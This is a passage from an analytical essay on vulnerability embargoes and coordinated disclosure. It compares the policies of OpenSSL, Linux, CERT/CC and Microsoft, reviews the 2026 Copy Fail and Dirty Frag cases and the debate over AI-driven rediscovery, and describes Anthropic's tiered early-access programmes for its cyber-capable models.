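OpenSSL published its first written policy in September 2014, five months after Heartbleed. The Register (2014) reported that operating system makers would get details and patches for high-severity flaws a few days early. In the policy, OpenSSL also told organisations not to use early notice as a selling point, a clause the current version lacks. OpenSSL did not want to keep its own list of trusted companies. According to IT World Canada, OpenSSL thought serious flaws were too rare to justify the work of signing and policing agreements. It now relies mainly on a list of operating system contacts that Openwall vets and maintains.

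When OpenSSL added premium support customers to its early notice list in 2020, it aimed to give seven days' notice or less, and only of high and critical flaws. It has since lengthened the notice to two weeks and included moderate flaws. OpenSSL may also notify projects derived from its code if they have many users and do the same for OpenSSL. It may drop a recipient that leaks or that, over time, does "not add value". The second ground is useful because it covers recipients that keep the flaws secret but contribute nothing.

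OpenSSL has stopped keeping low-severity flaws secret. A policy revision dated 17 June 2026, *Address some of the issues with the security policy* (Mráz, 2026), treated them like moderate flaws by default, which usually meant keeping them private until a release. By the end of October OpenSSL had reversed this, and it now fixes them in public and lists them in a weekly summary. If OpenSSL underrates a flaw, it risks publishing the fix before anyone has packages ready. In that case, it plans to put out a new release as soon as possible. Some maintainers would go much further. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists projects that doubt the value of embargoes for any flaw found with AI.

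### Named developers for hardware flaws

The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* describes a separate process for hardware flaws, which Linux developers wrote after Meltdown and Spectre. A chipmaker contacts a small security team, currently Linus Torvalds, Greg Kroah-Hartman and Thomas Gleixner. The team chooses developers who understand the affected code, and each developer personally promises to keep the flaw secret. The team is not a legal body and can't sign non-disclosure agreements, so it offers a memorandum of understanding instead. Anyone who breaks the promise is immediately removed from the case and isn't told about later ones.

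Two of the rules address what went wrong in 2017. The chipmaker should list everyone it has told or plans to tell, so that developers can talk to their counterparts at other companies. The developers can also bring in more experts as they need them. If the chipmaker has a compelling reason to object, it must do so within five working days, and silence counts as consent. Intel could not have kept Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical apart for two months under this process unless it had refused to use it.

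The process does not help organisations that only want to prepare. Companies kept misunderstanding this, so in October 2023 Cook's *Documentation* proposed wording clarifying that the group coordinates fixes and gives no advance notice to anyone else. Everyone outside the group gets the fix on the release date.

The kernel developers set no maximum length for an embargo, because nobody knows in advance how long a processor flaw will take to fix. They ask only for the shortest time in which everyone can prepare. They object to extending an embargo to suit a conference talk, which holds up finished work and forces them to keep adapting the unpublished patches as the rest of the kernel changes. A talk can help if it stops people from delaying, as Kaminsky's did in 2008 by giving slow vendors a deadline.

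### Advice for cases without a fixed group

FIRST's guidelines and CERT/CC's guidance cover flaws that may affect any mix of companies, so they can't rely on a membership list. The participants have to decide for each flaw who is needed. CERT/CC's exception for service providers would have helped Joyent in 2017, but this flexibility also makes it easier for participants to favour companies they know.

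A deadline prevents some delay. The US cyber security agency CISA publishes a flaw after 45 days if the manufacturer doesn't reply, according to *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2023). The researchers' own experience shows why such deadlines are useful. They found that customers of some web hosting companies could send email in other customers' names, and reported this to public bodies and critical infrastructure organisations in the Netherlands and Belgium. Even among organisations with a written disclosure policy, half of the reports were still unanswered after 90 days, with the problem unsolved.

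National law can also take the decision to publish away from the finder. Van Hove and colleagues note that Belgian law protects researchers who report flaws but requires them to get the national response team's permission before they publish.

### Microsoft's early notice to security companies

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft sends technical details of flaws to makers of security products shortly before its monthly updates, even though these companies don't write the patches for Windows. Their products can then block attacks on computers whose owners haven't installed the patch yet.

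To get early notice from Microsoft, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement, write its own protections and sell no attack tools. Ten days after each update, partners must comment on its quality. After 30 days, they must list the flaws they protected against and supply data on how those protections performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel a partner that doesn't meet the requirements. Of the rules compared here, only Microsoft's require regular evidence that early notice helped anyone.

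The contracts didn't prevent leaks. In March 2012 test code for attacking a newly patched Windows flaw appeared in public, and Microsoft (2012) said the code seemed to match details that MAPP partners had received. Two months later, Microsoft announced in its *MAPP Update* (2012) that it had expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

Two later cases are less certain. *Microsoft may revamp bug disclosures after suspected leak* (TechCentral, 2021) reports that Microsoft considered changing what it told some of MAPP's 81 participants, after a suspected leak before attacks on thousands of Exchange email systems. *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* (Babu) reports that in July 2025 Microsoft investigated whether Chinese hackers had learned through MAPP about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. It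 also reports that Microsoft's July patch had failed to fix one critical flaw completely. That gave attackers another way in, so the attacks alone don't show that anyone leaked.

Microsoft cut some partners' access that month without publicly establishing that there had been a leak. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the restriction applies wherever companies must report vulnerabilities to their government, which includes China. Under an older version of Microsoft's rules, new partners started with 24 hours' notice. Those subject to a reporting law now get six hours' notice and only general information, with no test code. Other new partners still get 24 hours, and experienced ones can get five days. Microsoft also invites a few companies to help test its guidance.

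Under the restriction, the security products that ordinary users in China rely on may be slower to block new attacks. In *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (The Wire China, 2025), Mei Danowski, who writes about Chinese cyber security, said it was reasonable for Microsoft to choose established companies such as Venustech and NSFOCUS if they weren't under sanctions. Other experts in the article worried that Chinese security companies are more willing to get involved in offensive hacking. Cutting the notice to six hours is a sensible compromise if Microsoft can't tell which partners are safe, although it leaves very little time to write and test a protection.

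### The rules side by side

| Rules | Ground for admission | Maximum length | Onward sharing | Sanction | Who may end the embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linux-distros | Ships fixes quickly to outside users | 14 days | Only colleagues working on the fix | Must report and investigate its own leaks, with no set penalty | The reporter, within the limit |
| OpenSSL | Makes an operating system or related library, or has a commercial relationship | Usually two weeks' notice | Not set out in detail | May lose future notice | OpenSSL |
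| Kernel hardware process | Has the expertise to help write the fix | None, but as short as possible | Only through the response team | Immediate and future exclusion | The parties, by agreement |
| FIRST and CERT/CC | Can help deal with the flaw | None fixed, though CERT/CC advises days to a few months | As the participants agree | May hear nothing next time | The participants, any of whom can leave |
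| MAPP | Sells products that block attacks on Microsoft's customers | Five days in the main tiers | Barred by contract | Suspension or expulsion | Microsoft |

Most of the sanctions amount to exclusion from future notice. This is a serious threat to a Linux distributor, which will soon need early notice again. It is a much weaker deterrent for a company that expects to be told only once, or for an employee who sells the details and leaves. MAPP also binds its partners by contract, but it still had to expel one.

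The length of an embargo depends mostly on whether a patch exists. OpenSSL can promise two weeks because it has usually written the fix before it sends the notice. A 14-day limit would have been far too short for Meltdown in June 2017, but reasonable for the distributors' final testing in December.

### Laws that add government recipients

In China, a rule in force since 1 September 2021 requires makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The report must include the product's name, model and version, the technical features of the flaw, and the harm it could do. Makers must report a flaw even if nobody has exploited it and no patch exists. The rule also forbids giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A researcher in China can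 therefore report a flaw in OpenSSL to the OpenSSL project, but apparently not to CERT/CC.

If this rule had existed in 2017, Lenovo would probably have had to tell the ministry about Meltdown within two days of hearing from Intel, more than a month before the public knew. The duty less clearly applies to a MAPP partner, since the flaw is in Microsoft's product, not the partner's. Even if it does, a partner with six or 24 hours' notice could wait until after the release to report, though one with five days' notice would have to report before it.

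The EU's duty is much narrower. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report only vulnerabilities that are being actively exploited, meaning that there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. (They must also report severe security incidents.) The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
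|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | A fuller notification |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A final report |

Anyone may report an unexploited flaw voluntarily, but no one has to. None of the flaws in the three cases would clearly have triggered the duty to report before its release date, because nobody had reliable evidence of attacks.

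The national team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available and to the authorities that supervise product safety. Ruohonen and Timmers point out that software sold online may be available everywhere, so every national team in the EU could hear about the report. Some companies and member states feared this during negotiations over the law. As a compromise, the law lets a national team delay passing a report on, for example if sharing it would create an imminent high risk. Ruohonen and Timmers think the grounds for delay are so loose that they could cover most cases.

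Such duties weaken an embargo because every agency that holds details of unpatched flaws is another place attackers could steal them from, and because a government may want to use the flaws itself. In *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), the think tank FDD accuses China of routinely using flaws in Microsoft's products for attacks. The other participants also can't exclude a ministry from the next case the way they could exclude a careless vendor.

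The reply is that governments need warning because they run important systems and can alert hospitals, power companies and others that no vendor would think to warn. CERT/CC's hurried first advice on Meltdown illustrates what happens when official defenders get no advance notice. The laws may also make companies easier to reach. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) found that the share of Germany's 40 largest listed companies with a disclosure programme rose from 50% in 2023 to over 90% in 2025. The few companies that answered the survey named EU law as one reason.

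The EU is roughly right to require manufacturers to report a flaw only once attackers are using it. At that point, secrecy protects users less and a warning is more urgent. Before then, a compulsory report adds risk and often gives the government little it can act on. The rule's weakness is the phrase "reliable evidence", because a manufacturer that doesn't want to report can be slow to accept that it has any.

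### Four requests for the same secret

Suppose the maintainers of Pixread, the imaginary image library, have a patch ready and know of no attacks. Four organisations ask for early notice. The first is a content network that uses Pixread to resize pictures for its customers' websites. The second is a Linux distribution whose volunteers package Pixread for 200,000 people and usually release fixes within four days. The third supplies software that hospitals use to view scans, and the fourth is a national cyber security agency. The table shows the result of applying each set of rules as if it covered Pixread.

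| Rules | Content network | Volunteer distribution | Hospital supplier | National agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linux-distros | No | Yes, if someone vouches for it | No | No |
| OpenSSL | Only with a commercial relationship | Yes, if it is on Openwall's list | Only with a commercial relationship | No clear ground |
| Kernel hardware process | Only an engineer needed for the fix | Only a developer needed for the fix | Only an engineer needed for the fix | Only an expert needed for the fix |
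| FIRST and CERT/CC | Perhaps, if it can block attacks | Yes | Yes, because it ships the library | Perhaps, as a coordinator |
| MAPP | Only if it sells a product that blocks attacks | No | No | No |
| China's rule | No | No | No | Yes, if a maker in China learns of the flaw |
| EU law | No | No | No | Only once attackers use the flaw |

The volunteers have the strongest claim to early notice, and Pixread's maintainers shouldn't refuse them because they have no company behind them. Linderud, of the volunteer distribution Arch Linux, has handled several embargoes. The maintainers should ask whether the volunteers can have a package ready on the day the embargo ends. Four days is a good record.

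The hospital supplier is the hardest case. It ships Pixread inside its own product, so no Linux distributor will fix that copy, yet it could not join linux-distros because it doesn't make an operating system. If it can release an update within days, it deserves the same two weeks' notice as the distributors. If it needs three months to test an update, two weeks' notice would add a possible leak and still leave the hospitals unprotected on the release date. In that case, it would do better with the kind of notice OpenSSL gives the public, which gives the release date and the flaw's severity one week ahead, so that hospitals can decide which machines to disconnect.

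The content network should get early notice if it can filter out malformed pictures before they reach its customers' servers, but a day or two would probably be enough. The agency has nothing to patch, so it could be told shortly before the release, in time to prepare advice for hospitals.

Even if attackers began using the flaw during those two weeks, EU law would not guarantee that the agency heard about it. Volunteers maintain both Pixread and the distribution, and Ruohonen and Timmers explain that the Act essentially covers open-source projects only when they are commercial. The Act also excludes cloud computing and medical devices, so the content network and the hospital supplier may have no duty to report either. The agency would have to rely on a commercial vendor that uses Pixread, such as a phone maker, to notice and report the attacks.

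## Preparing for a leak or a second discovery

Written rules can set who hears about a flaw and how long it should stay secret, but they can't guarantee that it will. Details of the 2008 DNS flaw came out 16 days early, Heartbleed was disclosed two days early, and Meltdown and Spectre were disclosed six days early. Organisers have to plan for early disclosure from the start. This planning became more urgent in 2026 because AI tools help more people find the same flaw and recognise a fix.

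### How embargoes end early

Embargoes end early in five main ways: a recipient talks, an outsider notices the fix, someone else finds the flaw, a vendor publishes too soon, or journalists work it out. In 2008 Matasano, a recipient, accidentally posted the explanation Kaminsky had given it in confidence. In 2014 a second company found Heartbleed, and OpenSSL decided to publish without waiting. In 2018 outsiders noticed hurried changes to Linux, and The Register put the clues together.

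LogoFAIL, a group of flaws in the software that starts a computer, is a simple case of a vendor publishing too soon. The release date was 6 December 2023, but according to jericho, Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on 28 November and later removed it. The removal can't have helped much, since anyone could have read or copied the advisory by then.

KRACK, the 2017 attack on Wi-Fi that eventually involved 84 vendors, is harder to classify. jericho blames OpenBSD for publishing its fixes "without regard to other vendors". The criticism is fair only if the finders hadn't agreed to an early fix. If they had, OpenBSD kept its word and the mistake was in the embargo terms. Either way, other vendors' customers were at risk because attackers could study the published fix to learn about the flaw.

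### Two simple models

Suppose each recipient has the same chance *p* of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of a leak is 1% for two recipients, about 10% for 20 and 53% for 150. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the DNS case can't show whether it is realistic. About 150 vendors kept that secret until the release date, but under these assumptions they would have had a 47% chance of doing so even at 0.5% each.

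The model is more useful for comparing plans. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking over 14 weeks, and that risk grows in proportion to time, telling all 150 recipients only two weeks before the release would cut the total risk from 53% to about 10%, which is a good argument for staggering the notice.

In practice, some recipients are more likely to leak than others, and their risks are not independent. One company may show the report to two people and another to 50, and a single break-in at a shared mailing list could expose everyone's copy. Nobody has a reliable count of past leaks from which to estimate *p*. jericho describes a Dell update that pointed to an AMD security notice, but couldn't tell whether Dell had broken an embargo or mislabelled its own flaw.

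The second model covers independent rediscovery, in which someone finds the flaw without being told of it. If others find it at a constant average rate *r*, the chance that at least one does within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The two rates below are also illustrations.

| Length of secrecy | Two finds a year | Two finds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4% | 37% |
| 14 days | 7% | 60% |
| Three months | 39% | 99.8% |

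A second discovery doesn't always make a flaw public. The Graz researchers who rediscovered Meltdown emailed Intel and kept quiet. If only one finder in ten published the flaw or used it in an attack, the 99.8% in the table would fall to 45%.

The rate isn't constant either. It can jump when someone publishes a related flaw, as probably happened with Heartbleed.

In these models, the smallest possible group isn't always the safest. Adding ten engineers to a group of two raises the chance of a leak by about five percentage points. Assuming a rate of two finds a month, the chance of rediscovery would fall by about 40 points if those engineers shortened the work from three months to two weeks. Adding ten people who only wanted to be informed would raise the risk of a leak by the same amount without saving any time.

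### Copy Fail: nobody told the distributors

Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that led Solar Designer to ask the kernel's security team for a week's warning of serious flaws. When the details and a working exploit came out at the end of April 2026, the major distributions had no fix ready because nobody had reported the flaw to their private mailing list, linux-distros.

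The kernel's security team had handled the report but, as usual, warned nobody. Greg KH (2026) explained in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* that the team's role ends once the fix is in the main code. When asked whether the report had included an exploit, he said he didn't remember, because it was "months and hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago".

The Linux kernel documentation strongly recommends that people who find a flaw not contact the linux-distros list until the developers have accepted a fix and the finders "fully understand" what the list will require of them.

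Copy Fail therefore doesn't fit any of the five categories. The distributors had no embargo for anyone to break, so better secrecy would not have helped them. They were in much the same position as Debian and Ubuntu on the evening of Heartbleed, and one email a week earlier would have helped.

### Dirty Frag: the fix was public before the warning

After Copy Fail, Hyunwoo Kim started looking for similar flaws and soon found the two that make up Dirty Frag. By the time Kim warned the distributors, the proposed fixes had been public for a week. Most of these dates come from *Dirty Frag*, an account by Laovakul and Pawanawiwat of the security firm Reconix.

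| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports the first flaw to the kernel's security team, and a patch appears on a public mailing list |
| 30 April | Kim reports the second flaw, and a patch for it also appears in public |
| 30 April, nine hours later | Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports the second flaw |
| 4 May | Chen publicly posts a better patch for the second flaw |
| 5 or 7 May (accounts differ) | Developers accept Chen's patch into the public networking code |
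| 7 May | Kim tells linux-distros, under a five-day embargo |
| 7 May | An outsider publishes an exploit for the second flaw |
| 7 May | Kim publishes a full account of both flaws, with an exploit |
| 8 May | Chen's patch reaches the main Linux kernel |

*Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (James, 2026) quotes a message from the outsider, who uses the name _SiCK, explaining what had happened. Brad Spengler, a security developer, had publicly compared the accepted patch to Copy Fail, and _SiCK built the exploit from that patch without knowing of the embargo. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, _SiCK said that no AI was involved in the discovery and added, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". That is correct, and an embargo gives little protection once a fix is public because people who never agreed to it can build an exploit from the fix.

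AI makes such fixes easier to spot. jefftk showed the Dirty Frag patch to three AI models, and all three identified it as a security fix. Given only the changed lines, without the developer's description, one model classified it as definitely a security fix, one as probably and one as probably not. This is weak evidence, because each model was run only once and there were no harmless patches for comparison, but it suggests that a vaguer description would hide a fix from some readers but not others.

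Laovakul and Pawanawiwat conclude that the embargo "was never really protecting the secret", only Kim's own exploit. They are mostly right. Kim had followed the kernel's instructions by waiting for developers to accept a fix before contacting linux-distros. But Linux developers review patches in public, so waiting gave attackers a week to study the flaw before the distributors heard of it. If Kim had told the distributors on 30 April, they would have had a week to prepare before the exploit appeared, and linux-distros' 14-day limit would not have expired until 14 May.

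Kim and the distributors had agreed in advance that Kim would publish everything if a third party published an exploit. This part of the plan worked well because they didn't have to negotiate during the emergency, and defenders got a reliable account with a temporary workaround the same day. The workaround was to switch off the affected parts of the kernel, which also disabled some VPN connections.

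But Kim published too much. _SiCK had revealed only one of the two flaws. Kim's exploit used both, and the other had no accepted fix. Its proposed patch was on a public list, but a finished exploit saves attackers work. AlmaLinux had updated kernels ready that day, while users of Ubuntu, Debian, Red Hat and SUSE had to wait. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*, Kim published at the distributors' request, and Microsoft reported limited attacks the next day that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. Kim could have published the explanation and the workaround at once and held back the exploit for a few days.

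*Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes a message in which Kim wrote that the patch had accidentally opened the way to another flaw, Fragnesia, which was exposed for about nine days. The distributors had no time to test the patch before the exploit came out. Their testing had caught two faulty OpenSSL patches in June 2014, but nobody knows whether it would have caught this problem.

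### How often people find the same flaw

Researchers were independently finding the same flaws long before AI tools existed. jericho mentions a Windows flaw from 2009 that at least six researchers found separately, including Will Dormann of CERT/CC. Nobody knows how many others found it and kept it to themselves.

Maintainers say that duplicate reports have become common in 2026. Clemens Lang of Red Hat sees several independent groups, all using AI, report the same flaw while it is still under embargo. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimates that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws are reported more than once. The Linux kernel documentation warns that flaws found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

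Bagnall's is the only numerical estimate, and it doesn't include the time between reports. In the rediscovery model, a one-in-three chance of a second find implies about 1.6 finds a year if Samba's flaws stay secret for three months, but more than ten a year if they stay secret for two weeks. At the first rate, a two-week embargo would be fairly safe. Maintainers could show which rate is closer by publishing the dates of duplicate reports once the flaws are fixed.

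These reports also include only people who told the maintainers. Someone who looks for a flaw to use in an attack doesn't file a duplicate report, so the true rate of rediscovery is higher. We don't know what share of finders are hostile, and that share matters more to users than the number of duplicates.

### Do embargoes still help?

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects. On 28 April, Stanley wrote on the public oss-security mailing list about being "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a researcher had found with AI, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo.

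Stanley also worried that developers were pasting embargoed details into AI services, which might train new models on them and reveal the flaws to other users. This argument is weaker, at least for short embargoes. According to iTnews, the developer Greg Dahlman replied that training a model takes far longer than even a 14-day embargo. Stanley's colleagues put the delay at about six months and pointed out that some services promise in their business contracts to keep customers' data separate. Stanley wasn't sure that the services would keep such promises.

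Stanley's follow-up message made a better, more practical case. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but so many reports were coming in that people made mistakes and broke embargoes before the distributors had enough warning. He argued that many more volunteers could help if reports were public from the start. Jacob Bachmeyer added that the work of keeping a flaw secret can delay the patch. He suggested treating a duplicate report as a possible signal to drop the embargo and fix the flaw faster.

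Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, had already gone further. "Embargoes now play against security", he wrote, because users stay exposed while everyone waits. He removes unnecessary details from the description of a fix, adds the fix to the code and issues a release. In his view, attackers don't need the best AI model, because a determined attacker can run a small one many times. jericho cites a test by the company Aisle that partly supports this. Eight small, cheap models all recognised a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic's much larger Mythos model had found. But Aisle had given them the relevant piece of code, so the test left out most of the search.

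Tarreau's approach makes distributors' work harder. Yves-Alexis Perez, who drew up Debian's Heartbleed timeline in 2014, objected that vague descriptions also hide security fixes from the people who package the code, and that they "definitely miss things". Greg Kroah-Hartman answered that from the end of 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would make all projects report their security fixes, so distributors could follow those reports. That is little help, because it leaves distributors without a warning for more than a year, and the Act covers few projects that volunteers run without a commercial purpose.

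Kroah-Hartman shares Tarreau's doubts about embargoes. He told the list that different groups report the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted. If that is typical, a long embargo on a kernel flaw mainly delays the fix.

Lucas Holt, who develops the small operating system MidnightBSD, told Stanley that small projects are less likely to be widely scanned than large, popular ones, even if an AI tool could find flaws in them. A hobbyist who hears about a flaw during the workday can't fix it until the evening, and then has to test the patch and spend a few hours on the release. Holt asked for a few days rather than 90, and wanted anyone who publishes a flaw at once to include a possible patch.

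Bagnall argued, on different grounds, that coordinating the release of everyone's fixes has become more important because AI also makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch. He thought the right process might depend on how people install the software, since upgrading some cloud systems is a full-time job, while a workstation can update its web tools automatically.

I find the doubters most convincing about the period before a patch exists, and Bagnall about the period after it.

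Before a patch exists, a long embargo on a popular project leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, and it keeps out people who could help. Once a patch exists, distributors still need a few days to package it, and publishing it without warning gives attackers a head start. A short embargo at that point can prevent this, but only if the patch can stay private. Linux reviews its patches in public, so Tarreau's approach suits the kernel better than it would suit Samba or a hobbyist's project.

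### What the kernel and DNS projects decided

On 6 May Linus Torvalds proposed a rule that would treat any security flaw found by AI as public. Under the Linux kernel's current documentation, people who find a flaw with AI should treat it as public but not publish the code that triggers it. For other flaws, the kernel team may hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and large, coordinated rollouts.

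The AI rule is easy to state, but it should depend on how many other people are likely to be looking, and the finder's choice of tool is only a rough guide to that. A flaw that an AI tool finds in an obscure driver may go unnoticed by anyone else for months. After Copy Fail, by contrast, people were searching for similar flaws with or without AI.

DNS software developers have more vulnerability reports than they can easily handle. *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), a joint talk by developers of several DNS programs, gives figures for BIND, which ISC maintains. BIND's developers published eight vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 11 in 2026 by 20 May. They had assessed 130 outside reports, of which fewer than 10% were valid, and had another 500 internal finds to check. On one slide, the speakers warned of independent rediscovery and added "Embargos not upheld".

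Coopersmith listed these developers among those who seemed to agree with Stanley, but for BIND that is an overstatement. Under *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), ISC keeps the main parts of the embargo. It still writes fixes in private, adds them to the public code just before a release, and gives early notice of flaws that score 7 or higher out of 10 for severity. It now expects to release security fixes every month instead of about once a quarter, so finished fixes will not wait as long. It also publishes its tests for each flaw straight away, because AI tools could find most of them anyway. ISC planned to review these changes at the end of 2026.

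Operators can also buy early notice of BIND flaws. Slides from the Japanese operators' group DNSOPS.JP (2026) recommend paid support partly for this reason, and list three days' notice for ISC's basic plan and five for the higher ones. The money helps fund BIND's development, but it also makes how early an operator can patch depend partly on its budget.

### A plan for an early end

Suppose Pixread's two maintainers have a patch for the malformed-picture flaw and want to give 20 distributors ten days' notice. With the illustrative rates above, the chance of a leak is about 10%, and at two finds a month the chance of a second discovery is 48%. They will probably need a plan for releasing early, and most of it has to be ready before they send the first email.

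**Maintainers and distributors should have something to release on any day of the embargo.** The maintainers should finish the patch before they tell the distributors, and keep it out of the public code until the release. If they have to review the patch in public, they should tell the distributors on the day it first appears there. Each distributor should build a package on the first day and use the rest of the time for testing, so that an early release means a less tested package rather than no package. The maintainers should also test a workaround, such as turning off image uploads.

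In 2014 OpenSSL had no list of the companies that Google had warned, and one of Red Hat's engineers was asleep when distributors asked for details. Pixread's maintainers need a list of everyone who has been told about the flaw, with a contact for each who can respond at any hour. Either maintainer should be able to order the release without waiting for the other.

**A project can write a holding statement in advance.** FreeBSD's developers could say almost nothing when rumours about Meltdown spread in January 2018. Pixread's statement could be three sentences long: "Pixread has a serious flaw in the way it opens pictures. We are preparing a fix and will publish it today. Until then, turn off image uploads from people you don't trust." This gives users instructions without explaining the flaw.

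**Agree what triggers a release.** The maintainers and distributors could adopt something like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes an exploit or a correct explanation | Publish the statement at once and all available fixes within hours, but no exploit |
| Someone attacks users through the flaw | Do the same, and warn the authorities |
| A second finder reports the flaw privately | Ask the finder to keep quiet, and move the release to within three days |
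| Someone publicly identifies the patch as a security fix | Release within a day |
| A journalist asks about an accurate rumour | Ask for a short delay, and prepare to release that day |
| A recipient sends the details to the wrong person | Find out who has seen them, and release early if that isn't clear |

After a second report, OpenSSL published within hours in 2014, and Intel kept to its original date in 2017. The three-day response to a private second report is a compromise between the two. It is reasonable here only because the patch already exists. Without a patch, the maintainers would do better to invite the second finder to help write one.

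The hospital supplier, the content network, CERT/CC and the distributions outside the private list will need to act on the day of release. The maintainers should collect their addresses in advance and draft a message with the affected versions, the workaround and a link to the patch. They can send it at release, when it no longer risks revealing the flaw early. Many of these organisations may not know on the first day that they use Pixread. Direct emails persuaded more operators to patch Heartbleed even three weeks after it became public.

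## Giving selected organisations early access to AI models in 2026

Pixread's maintainers have one flaw to keep secret, whereas in April 2026 Anthropic knew of thousands of unpatched flaws in other people's software, and its model Claude Mythos Preview kept finding more. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model first, through Project Glasswing. Google and OpenAI ran similar programmes, and by November outsiders were measuring what Glasswing had achieved.

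### From invitations to applications

Anthropic chose the first participants itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic. The others were four large software and cloud companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three makers of chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Amazon Web Services and Cisco, which had both learned of Heartbleed at the same time as the public, had early access this time. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

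Partners could use the model only for defence. They could search their own software and open-source software for flaws, examine compiled programs without the source code, and attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

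On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate is the closest Anthropic came to publishing a selection criterion. It resembles the best argument for telling Linux distributors about flaws early, which is that so many people depend on them.

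In October Anthropic replaced invitations with applications. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which relaxes the safeguards on Anthropic's models by a different amount.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
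| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The first two tiers differ greatly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 cyber tasks. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards.

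At the second tier, protection against misuse depends mostly on checking applicants and monitoring what they do. Anthropic asks for background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of the team's past work. It normally keeps members' data to check for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

Organisations chosen in April still had an advantage in October, because existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, the highest tier. New applicants have to show that they need it, and Anthropic tells them that running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify.

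### Who had no access

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, points out that all the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Some of the 40 unnamed organisations may have been based elsewhere, but most firms outside the United States had no access until at least June.

| Stage | New participants | Still outside |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Twelve launch partners and over 40 others | Independent researchers, most smaller maintainers, most firms outside the United States, and firms barred by country or ownership |
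| 2 June | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Independent researchers, most smaller maintainers and barred firms |
| 6 October | Anyone who passes the checks, with individuals limited to Defense Access | Barred firms, and people who can't or won't verify their identity |

Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China or Russia. Since September 2025 it has also refused companies whose majority owners are in unsupported countries, wherever the companies operate. That rule excludes Lenovo, which had early notice of Meltdown in 2017. If Lenovo's software contains flaws that Mythos could find, the people at risk include many American users.

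Smaller maintainers got help in other ways. They could apply to a separate Anthropic programme for open-source projects, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and reported what it found. It later added a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But each report gives a maintainer more work, and only those with access to the model can use it to check the report and write a patch.

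The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had proposed a way of making these choices a year earlier, in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Under its proposal, a developer would promote wide access to a model's low-risk cyber abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except a few chosen defenders. To choose those defenders, the developer would consider their role (what they protect) and their maturity (how well they can use the tool and keep it secure). The institute wanted defenders to get some access even under the strictest approach, so that they could prepare for attackers having the same abilities.

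Glasswing in April was close to the strictest approach, and the October tiers are a form of managed access. The proposal also helps explain why small maintainers joined late. A volunteer project may protect millions of people but have no security team, so it scores highly on role and poorly on maturity. A programme that weighs maturity heavily will leave out some of the software that most needs attention, unless somebody else scans it.

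### When Anthropic publishes the flaws

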